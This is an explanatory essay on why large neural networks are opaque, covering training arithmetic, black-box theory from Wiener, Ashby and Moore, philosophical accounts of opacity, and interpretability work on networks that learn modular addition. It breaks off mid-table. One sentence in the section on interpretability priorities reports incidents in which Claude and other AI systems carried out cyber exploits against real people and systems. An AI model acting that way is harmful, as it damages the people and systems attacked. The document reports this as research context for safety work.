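# Why large neural networks are black boxes: size, learned knowledge and the difficulty of explaining their reasoning

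## What a trained neural network is and what explaining its decision means

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, connected arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the parameters. Training repeatedly runs example data through the network, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict protein structures all use such networks, the largest of which have many billions of parameters.

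The people who run a neural network can print every parameter and record every intermediate result between a question and its answer. Yet they usually cannot say why the network gave that answer and not another. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model that summarises a document picks certain words over others. Such a system is usually called a "black box", a term from systems theory for something that people study only through its inputs and outputs.

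In a talk published as *AI3SD Video*, the philosopher William McNeill (2022) found it puzzling that designers could be missing anything about their networks, since they know everything that goes on inside them, usually know the training data, and chose the training method themselves. McNeill uses this puzzle to study explanation. If the designers lack no fact about the parts, they must lack some particular kind of explanation, and it is useful to work out which kind.

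### One neuron and one step of training

The arithmetic units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection into a neuron has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the input on that connection counts. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

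Take a neuron with two inputs, 1 and 2. Its weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and its bias is 0.1. The total is

0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × 2 + 0.1 = 0.1.

A common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The total here is positive, so the neuron's output, called its activation on this input, is 0.1. The bend at zero makes ReLU nonlinear. Without a nonlinear function between them, multiple layers of neurons would collapse into a single set of weighted sums and could do no more than one layer can.

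Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search for the network whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the right answers in the example data. They give the squared error as one common measure of this deviation. Half the squared error is slightly more convenient. If the right output for the inputs above is 1, the loss is ½ × (0.1 − 1)² = 0.405.

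The standard method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each parameter, it calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameter in the opposite direction by the slope times a small number called the learning rate, here 0.1. The error is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The slope for a weight is the error times the input on that connection, and the slope for the bias is the error itself.

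| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the input 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.59 |
| Weight on the input 2 | −0.25 | −1.8 | −0.07 |
| Bias | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.19 |

With the new numbers the same inputs give 0.59 − 0.14 + 0.19 = 0.64, and the loss falls to about 0.065.

A person picked the loss, the learning rate and the example, but nobody chose the value −0.07, which came out of the arithmetic. In a real network, a random number generator usually supplies the starting weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that the difficulty starts here, because developers settle the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final values of the parameters. To that extent, they do not determine how the network solves its problem. Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) compares this with ordinary software, where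 a programmer can call a variable "last_character_typed" so that the next reader knows what it holds. A network's developers can identify a quantity only by its position, as the activity of a certain node in a certain layer.

Explaining a single neuron's output hardly requires names. One input added 0.5, the other subtracted 0.5, and the bias added 0.1, which fully explains the neuron's first output of 0.1.

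### From one neuron to a language model

Engineers arrange neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. To train all the layers together, the backpropagation algorithm starts from the loss and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight in the network. The rest of each training step is the same as in the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard description of a trained image network, in which the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns the intermediate patterns during training, without engineers specifying them.

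A language model is a network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each token's vector runs through the whole network. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Two kinds of component alternate in updating it. An attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It calculates which tokens are relevant to which for each text, so the vector for "she" can take in information from the name that "she" refers to. A block of neurons then processes each token's vector separately. Both components read the running vector and add their results to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the components added. The model uses the last token's final vector to calculate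 a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 runs of the network, and asking why it gave that answer means asking about all of them. Every run uses the same weights, which stay fixed after training, but the activations differ from token to token.

In the first stage of a language model's training, the right answer is the token that came next in an existing text, and the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

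According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), trained neural networks are fully transparent in a "straightforwardly mathematical sense". But nobody can, in general, translate a network's formula into statements about the things it makes predictions about that would show how the formula's parts contribute to the output.

### What would count as an explanation

Zednik considers several kinds of explanation equally legitimate, much as we can explain a person's behaviour by brain mechanisms, by computations or by beliefs and desires. One of Zednik's examples is a bank's system that rates loan applicants from data such as income, age and home address. If the system rates an applicant as too risky, she may ask why.

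She may want a list of the entries on her form that caused the decision, which might include her low income. Anyone who can run the network can check the list by changing an entry and submitting the form again. But the list applies only to her case. Because the parts of a network interact, a low income could matter a lot at her address and very little at another.

A rule such as "The network turns down applicants under 25 who earn less than £20,000" also predicts decisions on new applications, which could refute it. But even a rule that has never failed can be wrong about how the network decides. The network might use only the applicant's address, in a town where young, badly paid people live in the same few streets. The rule would then hold until some of them moved.

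A mechanism is an account of which internal parts compute what and how their results combine into the rating. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends searching for mechanisms with strategies from the life sciences, on the grounds that safety requires understanding how a system is organised to do what it does. Researchers test such an account by intervention. They switch off a part or change its activation, and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. Amodei reports that when Anthropic amplified an internal pattern that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the pattern plays roughly the role its label suggests, but much weaker evidence that anyone could explain a particular sentence about San Francisco, because many other parts also contribute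 to that sentence.

For the single neuron, one short sum lists the causes of the output, predicts the output for any other inputs and describes the mechanism. A complete printout of a large network's arithmetic also contains every cause, and in principle someone could use it to calculate the output for any new input or the effect of any intervention. But nobody would accept it as an explanation, because no person could follow it.

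Zednik uses a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the items the person could cite to explain the output. These items depend on who is asking. A bank teller needs to know what the inputs and outputs stand for, while an engineer who has to improve the system needs internal variables that she can identify and change. Even for the engineer, individual parameters may be the wrong items, since networks often represent abstract properties that do not map neatly onto them. An explanation that people can use therefore has to be far shorter than the computation it explains, and it may leave out something that mattered.

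How much of a network an explanation should cover is partly a practical question. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a full understanding of the mechanisms inside the company's models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned substantially towards research that could help safety work soon. Some of this research investigates incidents in which Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on which circumstances drove its decision.

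### Opaque to whom, and about what

People call neural networks opaque for largely unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy.

Secrecy can make even a simple program a black box. A common example is COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary. Yet according to work by Cynthia Rudin, cited by Doboszewski and Elder, its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. Opacity can also come from a reader's lack of training, which education would fix.

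Neither disclosure nor mathematical training is enough to make a large network's answers explainable. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but having them does not enable a person to explain its answers. The people who build a model have its parameters and know the mathematics as well as anybody, yet Zednik remarks that they are often the first to call for additional explanations. Secrecy is a serious obstacle for outside researchers, who can reach many leading models only through a company's interface. But the harder problem is the opacity that remains for experts with full access, and of Burrell's three forms of opacity, only the one that comes from scale and complexity could account for it.

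The philosopher Anders Søgaard named two ways a network can be opaque, even to experts with full access to it. In Doboszewski and Elder's summary, inference-opacity concerns why the network gives a certain output for a certain input, while training-opacity concerns why its parameters have the values they do, given the training data.

Adding a second example is enough to make training hard to trace, even for the single neuron. The new example has inputs 1 and 0 and a right answer of 0. If the neuron trains on the original example first, it ends up with weights of 0.512 and −0.07 and a bias of 0.112. If it trains on the new example first, it ends up with weights of 0.44 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.04. In the second case, the new example lowers the neuron's total for the original inputs to −0.02. The ReLU turns this into zero, and because the slope there is also zero, the original example then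 changes nothing. The data, starting point and learning rate are the same in both cases, so the order alone determines whether the original example changes the weights and bias.

Philosophers disagree about whether training itself is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) locates the opacity in the finished model and treats the training procedure as well understood, since students in a first machine learning course often have to write their own version of backpropagation. Stein and Raidl in effect reply that one can know the procedure without understanding what it does over a long run. They cite the effort researchers have put into explaining surprises such as grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its examples abruptly begins to get new cases right. They attribute the difficulty to training's sensitivity to the initial weights, its sensitivity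 to the data, and the way each update feeds back into the next. Networks would not learn as they do without these properties, so some of this opacity may be permanent. The two positions are compatible, because one can follow a single step, as in the table above, without understanding the path that billions of weights take through a long series of steps.

Stein and Raidl also expect that progress on how networks learn would help to explain what they predict, because a network's predictions result from its learning. The link seems fairly weak. Someone who could trace every weight in the bank's network back to the data would still have to find out what the network computes with those weights. Working out how the network rates applicants, in turn, might not reveal which past borrowers' records led it to rate them that way.

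## The black box in systems theory and how well neural networks fit it

The term "black box" originally described a device with an input and an output that an engineer either could not look inside or saw no reason to. Engineers, mathematicians and philosophers later worked out how much anyone can learn about such a device from outside, and found some limits that no test can overcome. A trained neural network is an odd case for this theory because its developers can look at everything inside it and still struggle to explain its answers.

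### From circuits to a general theory

Electrical engineers used the idea of a black box before it had a name. In 1921 Franz Breisig described circuits with a pair of input terminals and a pair of output terminals using only equations for their voltages, regardless of the wiring in between. The name became popular during the Second World War at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a radar laboratory kept amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) adopted the concept from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and applied it across a range of sciences, including the study of the brain.

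The mathematician Norbert Wiener named that field in *Cybernetics* (1948). In a preface for the 1961 edition, he noted that people used "black box" and "white box" rather loosely, and defined both terms. A black box performs a definite operation on its present and past input, but we do not necessarily know anything about the structure that performs it. In a white box, engineers have built in the relation between input and output, following "a definite structural plan" to get a result they chose in advance.

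Wiener also explained how to imitate a black box without opening it. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into several white boxes, each of which computes one simple, known function. The engineer then multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the product over time. Each average measures how much that white box's function contributes to the black box's behaviour.

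A toy version has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. Suppose the black box gives 1 for the inputs (1, 1), 5 for (1, −1), −1 for (−1, 1) and −5 for (−1, −1). Three white boxes compute x1, x2 and the product x1x2. The averages are

- with x1: (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 3
- with x2: (1 − 5 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 0
- with x1x2: (1 − 5 + 1 − 5) / 4 = −2

The formula 3x1 − 2x1x2 therefore reproduces the black box exactly, but the black box might contain no multiplication, only a list of four stored answers. Wiener pointed out that the white boxes could adjust themselves automatically until their combination matched the black box, although its internal structure "may be vastly different".

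Engineers call this system identification, which means building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Training a neural network closely resembles it, and Wiener also measured the fit by the mean squared error. But the engineer can interpret Wiener's result because he chose the simple functions in advance and knows that −2 is the contribution of the product of the inputs, whereas nobody chooses in advance what each neuron in a neural network will respond to.

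The philosopher Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes in 1963. It covers any physical, biological or social system and treats the system's structure as irrelevant. Bunge called the theory superficial for this reason, and said he had built it to show what a purely external approach can and cannot do. Predicting the output of a box with known properties is usually a well-defined problem, but working out what kind of box it is from its inputs and outputs often isn't, because many different boxes could produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

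### Ashby's procedure

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the black box. He took the problem from engineering, where a secret, sealed bomb-sight might develop a fault and someone would have to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. Ashby wanted a method that assumed nothing about the contents, so he imagined a box that had fallen from a flying saucer.

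The experimenter first decides what to count as input and output, which Ashby pictures as levers and dials. She then moves the levers and writes down their positions and the dial readings at each moment. Ashby calls this record the protocol. While she knows nothing about the box, moving the levers at random is as defensible as any other method.

In one of Ashby's examples, a lever has two positions, α and β, a dial has four readings, f, g, h and j, and the protocol covers 17 moments. The experimenter goes through it and notes which reading followed each combination of lever position and reading. Here every combination that occurs always leads to the same next reading:

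| Lever position | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

This table is the machine the experimenter has inferred. The experimenter can use it to predict what the box will do next, but it contains only information already in the protocol. Ashby concludes that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, all knowledge anyone can get from a black box comes from rearranging the protocol, "all that, and nothing more".

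The table has a gap because the dial never showed g while the lever was at β. The missing entry could be any of the four readings, so four different machines fit the record. More testing cannot decide between them, because none of the observed transitions leads back to g. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. An animal that learns during an experiment cannot return to its untaught state either, so psychologists use a new animal. Language models are easier to reset, because their weights stay fixed in use and an experimenter can usually restore the original state by starting a new conversation.

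Sometimes the same combination leads to different readings. Ashby describes a pendulum released at 30°. A quarter of a second later it is at 10°, and after another quarter-second it is at −24°. But if the experimenter holds the pendulum still at 10° and lets go, it moves only to 3° in the same time. The angle alone does not determine the pendulum's next position, so the experimenter has to add its speed to the list of variables. Another remedy is to look for stable probabilities, as one would with a roulette wheel. This is often necessary with chatbots, because software picks each token partly at random and the same question can get different answers. The probabilities from which the software picks are much more regular, so the box is easier to study if the experimenter can see them.

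### Different machines with the same behaviour

Even a complete table determines the machine only "up to an isomorphism", in Ashby's phrase. Two machines are isomorphic if relabelling the states of one turns its table into the table of the other. Ashby compares a heavy wheel, which hangs on a spring and turns in liquid, with a circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If their values are properly matched, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs in both. If the parts between input and output were covered, nobody could tell the two apart, even after infinitely many tests.

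Engineers take advantage of this by building the circuit to find out how a mechanical system will behave, perhaps before that system exists. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know the mechanism. Ashby also cites Claude Shannon's finding that an indefinitely large number of different networks of relays (electrically operated switches) can produce any given behaviour.

Edward F. Moore proved a related limit in 1956 for machines with finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other, non-isomorphic machines that would have given the same results, though some further experiment would tell them apart from the original. Moore reasoned that the rule an experimenter infers could be the complete rule of a small machine or just one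 part of the rule of a larger one.

Suppose a box has a button and a lamp. An experimenter presses the button 300 times, and the lamp lights on every third press. A machine with three states, which counts to three and starts again, would explain this. So would a machine with about 300 states that follows the same pattern up to the 300th press and then never lights the lamp again. The experiment proves that the box has at least three states, but not that it has only three. Fields stresses that this is no obstacle to ordinary science. The experimenter may assume that the box is a three-state machine and keep testing that assumption, but she cannot treat it as an established fact.

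Moore's theorem applies to a machine of unknown size. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most n states and can restart it at will, she can determine its behaviour with a finite number of tests, because any two such machines that behave differently will do so on some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs. Anyone who knows a neural network's architecture has a limit of this kind, but it is of little practical help. Even for a box with two buttons and at most 100 states, she might need sequences of 199 button presses, and there are 2¹⁹⁹ of those, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹.

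Even a box without memory can have an enormous number of possible functions. A box with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input patterns. If it has one on-off output, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. Each test of a new pattern halves the number of functions that remain possible. After 1,023 tests, two functions remain, and they give opposite outputs for the one untested pattern. Predicting that output requires an assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. With ten inputs, one can run the last test instead, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, too many to test them all.

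### Two networks for one task

All 1,024 tests together would settle which function the box computes and leave open how it does so. Neural networks small enough to check by hand have the same problem. Take the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. A network can do this by counting:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Its first neuron adds up the inputs, and its second becomes active only when the total exceeds one, which cancels the output. Another network can do the task by comparing the inputs:

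ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

One of its neurons is active when x1 is larger and the other when x2 is larger.

| Inputs | Neurons when counting | Output when counting | Neurons when comparing | Output when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

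The networks agree on all four on-off inputs, so an experimenter who can use only these inputs cannot tell which network she has. She could correctly say that it detects whether exactly one input is on, but she would be guessing if she said it does so by counting. Training could produce either network, depending on the starting weights. The rule about applicants' age and income leaves the same doubt about how the bank's network decides.

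The input (0.5, 0.5) separates the counting network from the comparing one. But a wider choice of inputs is not always enough. The network

1 + 2 ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1)

gives the same output as the comparing network for all inputs between 0 and 1, fractions included, and it has no neuron that becomes active only when x2 is larger.

Someone with access to the inside can tell the two networks apart without fractional inputs. She can read the weights, or she can set the inputs to 0 and 1 and switch off the second neuron. The output then stays at 1 in the counting network, where that neuron was already inactive, but drops to 0 in the comparing network.

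### Access and understanding

A person who can reach a language model only through a web service has a black box in the strict sense, because she can only send text and read the replies. Knowing that the model is a transformer narrows down what might be inside but does not reveal the weights, so she still faces the limits that Ashby described.

Her position changes if she downloads the weights. In Ashby's theory, a new choice of levers and dials makes a new box. Every activation is now another dial she can read, and every weight is another lever. Fields gives an example of how an extra dial can help. A certain Geiger counter typically reads 3 both at one metre from a particular cobalt source and at two metres from a caesium source four times as active. An observer with only the counter cannot tell the two situations apart, but one who can also measure distance or direction may be able to.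 Switching off a neuron in the two small networks helps in the same way.

By Wiener's definitions, a neural network with published weights is not a black box, since anyone can find out its full structure. It is not really a white box either, because the relation between its input and output came from training rather than a structural plan.

A person who has a network's weights still lacks an understanding of what they do, and more measurements do not automatically provide it. Ashby warned that as systems grow, an observer may receive all the information about a system and be overwhelmed by it. He advised such observers to stop trying to know the whole system and to aim for partial knowledge that is good enough for their purpose. Opening a device also does not settle how to describe it. Ashby mentions that a radio's electrical diagram of connections differs from its mechanical one, because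 an insulator holds two parts together while keeping their currents apart.

Ashby claimed that all real objects are black boxes. He argued that even a bicycle is one, because nobody sees the forces between the atoms that hold the metal together. If he was right, calling a neural network a black box doesn't distinguish it from any other object. But the two differ in what we don't understand about them. Most people can explain how a bicycle's pedals drive the back wheel without knowing anything about atoms. Developers know the lowest level of a neural network's computation completely, down to each multiplication, but they lack a similar higher-level explanation of how it works.

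### Whether the term still applies

Going by the definitions, the term is misleading for a network whose weights people can read. For Bunge, a black-box approach is one that leaves structure out of account, so the term describes a way of studying something and not a type of object. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, illustrates this with a city's air pollution. To estimate how much carbon dioxide the city produces, it is enough to know how much fuel enters it. Anyone could go and look at the chimneys, but the calculation is simpler without them. By this standard, a company that checks its own model only by sending it thousands of prompts is treating it as a black box, while a researcher down the corridor who switches off its neurons is not. (The sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" differently, for the way people stop thinking about how a technology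 or a scientific result works once it has become successful.)

The term "black box" can also do some practical harm. Some people may conclude that someone should open the system, which is probably right for a proprietary program such as COMPAS but would achieve much less for a large neural network. Others may wrongly conclude that the limits on outside testing also apply to researchers who have the weights, and so dismiss research on mechanisms.

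The philosopher Vincent Müller nevertheless applies the term to neural networks in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025). Like Zednik, he treats opacity as relative to a person. Opacity is shallow when the people affected by a decision do not know how the system reached it, but the institution running the system could find out. In "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. Müller reserves "deep opacity" for cases where experts could not possibly know what the system might do. He places networks that learn from data under black-box opacity and compares them to the human mind as behaviourists see it, with an input, an output and something unexplained in between.

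Müller cares about opacity because people need to justify decisions. An applicant who asks why a bank rejected her for a credit card wants reasons that would make the decision fair, not a list of physical causes. Müller cites Durán and Formanek's definition that a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them all. Someone who has a network's weights can access every step of its calculation but cannot survey them all, let alone see a justification in them. The network is therefore still, in effect, a black box to the applicant, even if she can read its billions of weights.

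This is convincing for the applicant but less so for researchers, as the comparison with behaviourism shows. Behaviourists leave the inside of the mind out of their theories, whereas researchers who have a network's weights can read and change anything inside it. Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge pattern depended on that access. With more work, researchers may also come to understand numbers they cannot interpret today, whereas someone limited to a box's fixed levers and dials can never learn more than its protocol contains. It seems best to keep "black box" for cases where people have only the inputs and outputs, and to call a network "opaque" when they can see inside it but cannot explain what they see.

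## The view that networks are opaque because nobody wrote what they know

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a simple machine and teaching it much as one teaches a child. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which he thought people aimed for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment of the calculation.

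Many people still explain the opacity of neural networks by saying that nobody wrote what they know. Someone who writes a payroll program has to decide how to calculate the tax, and that decision survives in the variable names, the comments and the programmer's memory. If a payslip is wrong, a colleague can compare what the program does with what the programmer meant it to do. A trained network has no author's plan to compare it with. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's view that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network carries out, because the algorithm develops by itself during training.

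Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991, as a graduate student in robotics. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he drove a military Humvee through city streets while a neural network learned to match his steering to the view from a camera. After a few minutes of training, he would let the network steer. On one drive the Humvee swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He couldn't look for a faulty rule, as he could have in an ordinary program, so he had to show the network many different images and record its responses. He eventually found that it had been using the grass along the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge looked different.

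The rule about grass can be stated in one sentence, but Pomerleau hadn't written it. He had chosen the drives and done the steering. Wherever grass lined the road, following the grass produced the same steering as following the road, so training didn't favor either rule. Pomerleau later called his system "a poor man's version" of the networks in newer machines, which suggests that size was not his main difficulty.

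### How training builds structure without a planner

Researchers who study complex systems call a structure self-organised if it arises from the interactions of many parts rather than from central control. Stein and Raidl argue that networks self-organise in roughly this sense during training. In their view, three properties make training hard to understand. They cite experiments on two of them and derive the third, feedback, from the rule that updates the weights.

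One of these is sensitivity to the starting weights. A ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on a tiny difference in where it starts. Stein and Raidl give the example of a rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Applied ten times, it turns 0.51 into about 0.53 but 0.52 into about 0.996. In neural networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution from which the software draws them. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that drawing them from a different range could change the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points. In experiments by He and colleagues in 2015, a network learned its task with one distribution of starting weights but failed with another that differed in a single setting.

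It is hard to follow any weight separately because the slope that determines its next step depends on the other weights, and moving it changes their slopes in turn. A small change in the data can also have large effects. Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network trained with the altered image gave different predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

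Weather forecasters face a similar sensitivity but cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas developers know the starting weights, the data and the update rule, and can run the training again. Even so, according to Stein and Raidl, developers cannot foresee even roughly what a choice will lead to without trying it. Choosing how to draw the starting weights is often guesswork. Because learning depends on these properties, Stein and Raidl suspect that methods for making existing networks less opaque "might be a pipe dream", and that the alternative is to build interpretable systems from the outset.

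This conclusion goes further than their evidence. In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned. Stein and Raidl's three properties all concern how networks learn, as does Søgaard's training-opacity. But an unpredictable process can have a readable result. Nobody can predict which side of the roof the ball will land on, but anyone can look afterwards. Showing that the learned content is also opaque requires a separate argument.

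### Quantities without names

Paul Humphreys made such an argument about what he called representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), Humphreys accepts that people build the hardware, software and architecture. But he argues that the computer constructs the details of the internal representations, which may stand for aspects of the world that people are not used to thinking about.

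For example, a psychiatrist who helps build a model of brain scans can pick out quantities that colleagues already understand, such as the thickness of the cortex. A deep network that receives the raw scans constructs its own intermediate quantities, and psychiatrists may have no name for them. Humphreys calls such representations implicit, because people need some inference or transformation to work out what they refer to. For deep networks, the right transformation is often unknown. Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable.

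Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates how much this reduces the role of scientists. People still define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance. The opacity also matters only for some purposes. A cancer biologist who wants a mechanism has to match the parts of a model to molecules and processes, which is not feasible with the large models that predict best. But a biologist who only wants to sort tumours into molecular types can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements.

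Ratti is probably right that scientists keep a good deal of control, but this doesn't answer Humphreys's point about representations, because scientists can choose the data without knowing how the network represents them. Pomerleau chose his own data and still had to discover that his network was using the grass beside the road to steer. Experiments can test whether people can find the missing transformation, and the clearest results come from small networks that learned arithmetic.

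### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the full algorithm the networks had learned. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, it works like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 gives 3. Their task used a modulus of 113. The networks received each number as a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

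The algorithm is easier to follow on the 12-hour clock. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes its steps in general form:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. If each hour is 30°, then 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, which rise and fall like waves as the number increases. For 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87, and for 7 they are −0.87 and −0.5.
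2. It combines the two points with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to the angle 90°, which is three hours.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the combined point. The answer 3 gets the highest possible score, 1.

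The answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. With a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answers would score more than 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation at several frequencies, each with a different angle per number, and adds up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second frequency of 150° per number is enough to separate 3 from the rest:

| Possible answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 9 |
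|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 30° per number | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Score at 150° per number | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The trained networks used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). No one had programmed a sine, a cosine or an angle into them. The researchers found the waves with a Fourier transform, a standard method for rewriting a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They checked the explanation by removing particular frequencies and seeing how the network's performance changed.

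Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The networks show grokking, in which success on new cases comes abruptly, but the waves grew gradually while the networks were still relying on memorised answers. The jump came late, as training removed the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been interfering with the general method.

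Here, understanding what a network had learned helped people explain how it learned. Stein and Raidl expect mainly the reverse, that understanding how networks learn will help explain what they have learned. The result also counts against the stronger version of their pessimism, because these networks learned through gradient descent, with all its feedback, and researchers were still able to interpret them afterwards. But the task was tiny and its mathematics was well known. If the network had relied on unknown mathematics, a Fourier transform might have revealed nothing.

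### Different methods for the same sums

A programmer who writes code to add numbers knows which method it uses. Even a complete explanation of one trained network, however, may not apply to another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks trained on modular addition can learn an algorithm other than the rotation method, which the paper calls the clock.

The alternative, the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines. For 8 and 7, at 240° and 210°, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, the points are at 30° and 60°, and the midpoint lies in the exact opposite direction, 45°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to work out which cut the midpoint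 is on. This fails if the two numbers sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every cut, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

The algorithm a network learns depends on its design and training settings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn methods that do not use the trigonometric identities. Both algorithms give the right sums, so a network's ordinary answers do not show which one it uses, as with the counting and comparing networks.

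The solutions vary less than the two names suggest, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that they are all versions of one abstract procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic patterns and trigonometric identities in an image generator that works with pictures of the numbers and had learned to produce the picture of their sum. Training seems to leave the details open, while the mathematics of the task restricts which methods work. If this holds for other tasks, researchers would not have to start from scratch with every new network.

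Multiplication was harder to read. Networks also learn to multiply with a modulus, but earlier researchers who looked for waves in them found every frequency at once, and it seemed that the networks used a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the analysis. The ordinary Fourier transform suits addition. Multiplication needs a different version of it, based on the fact that for a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number. With a modulus of 7, that number can be 3:

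| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 that gives it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

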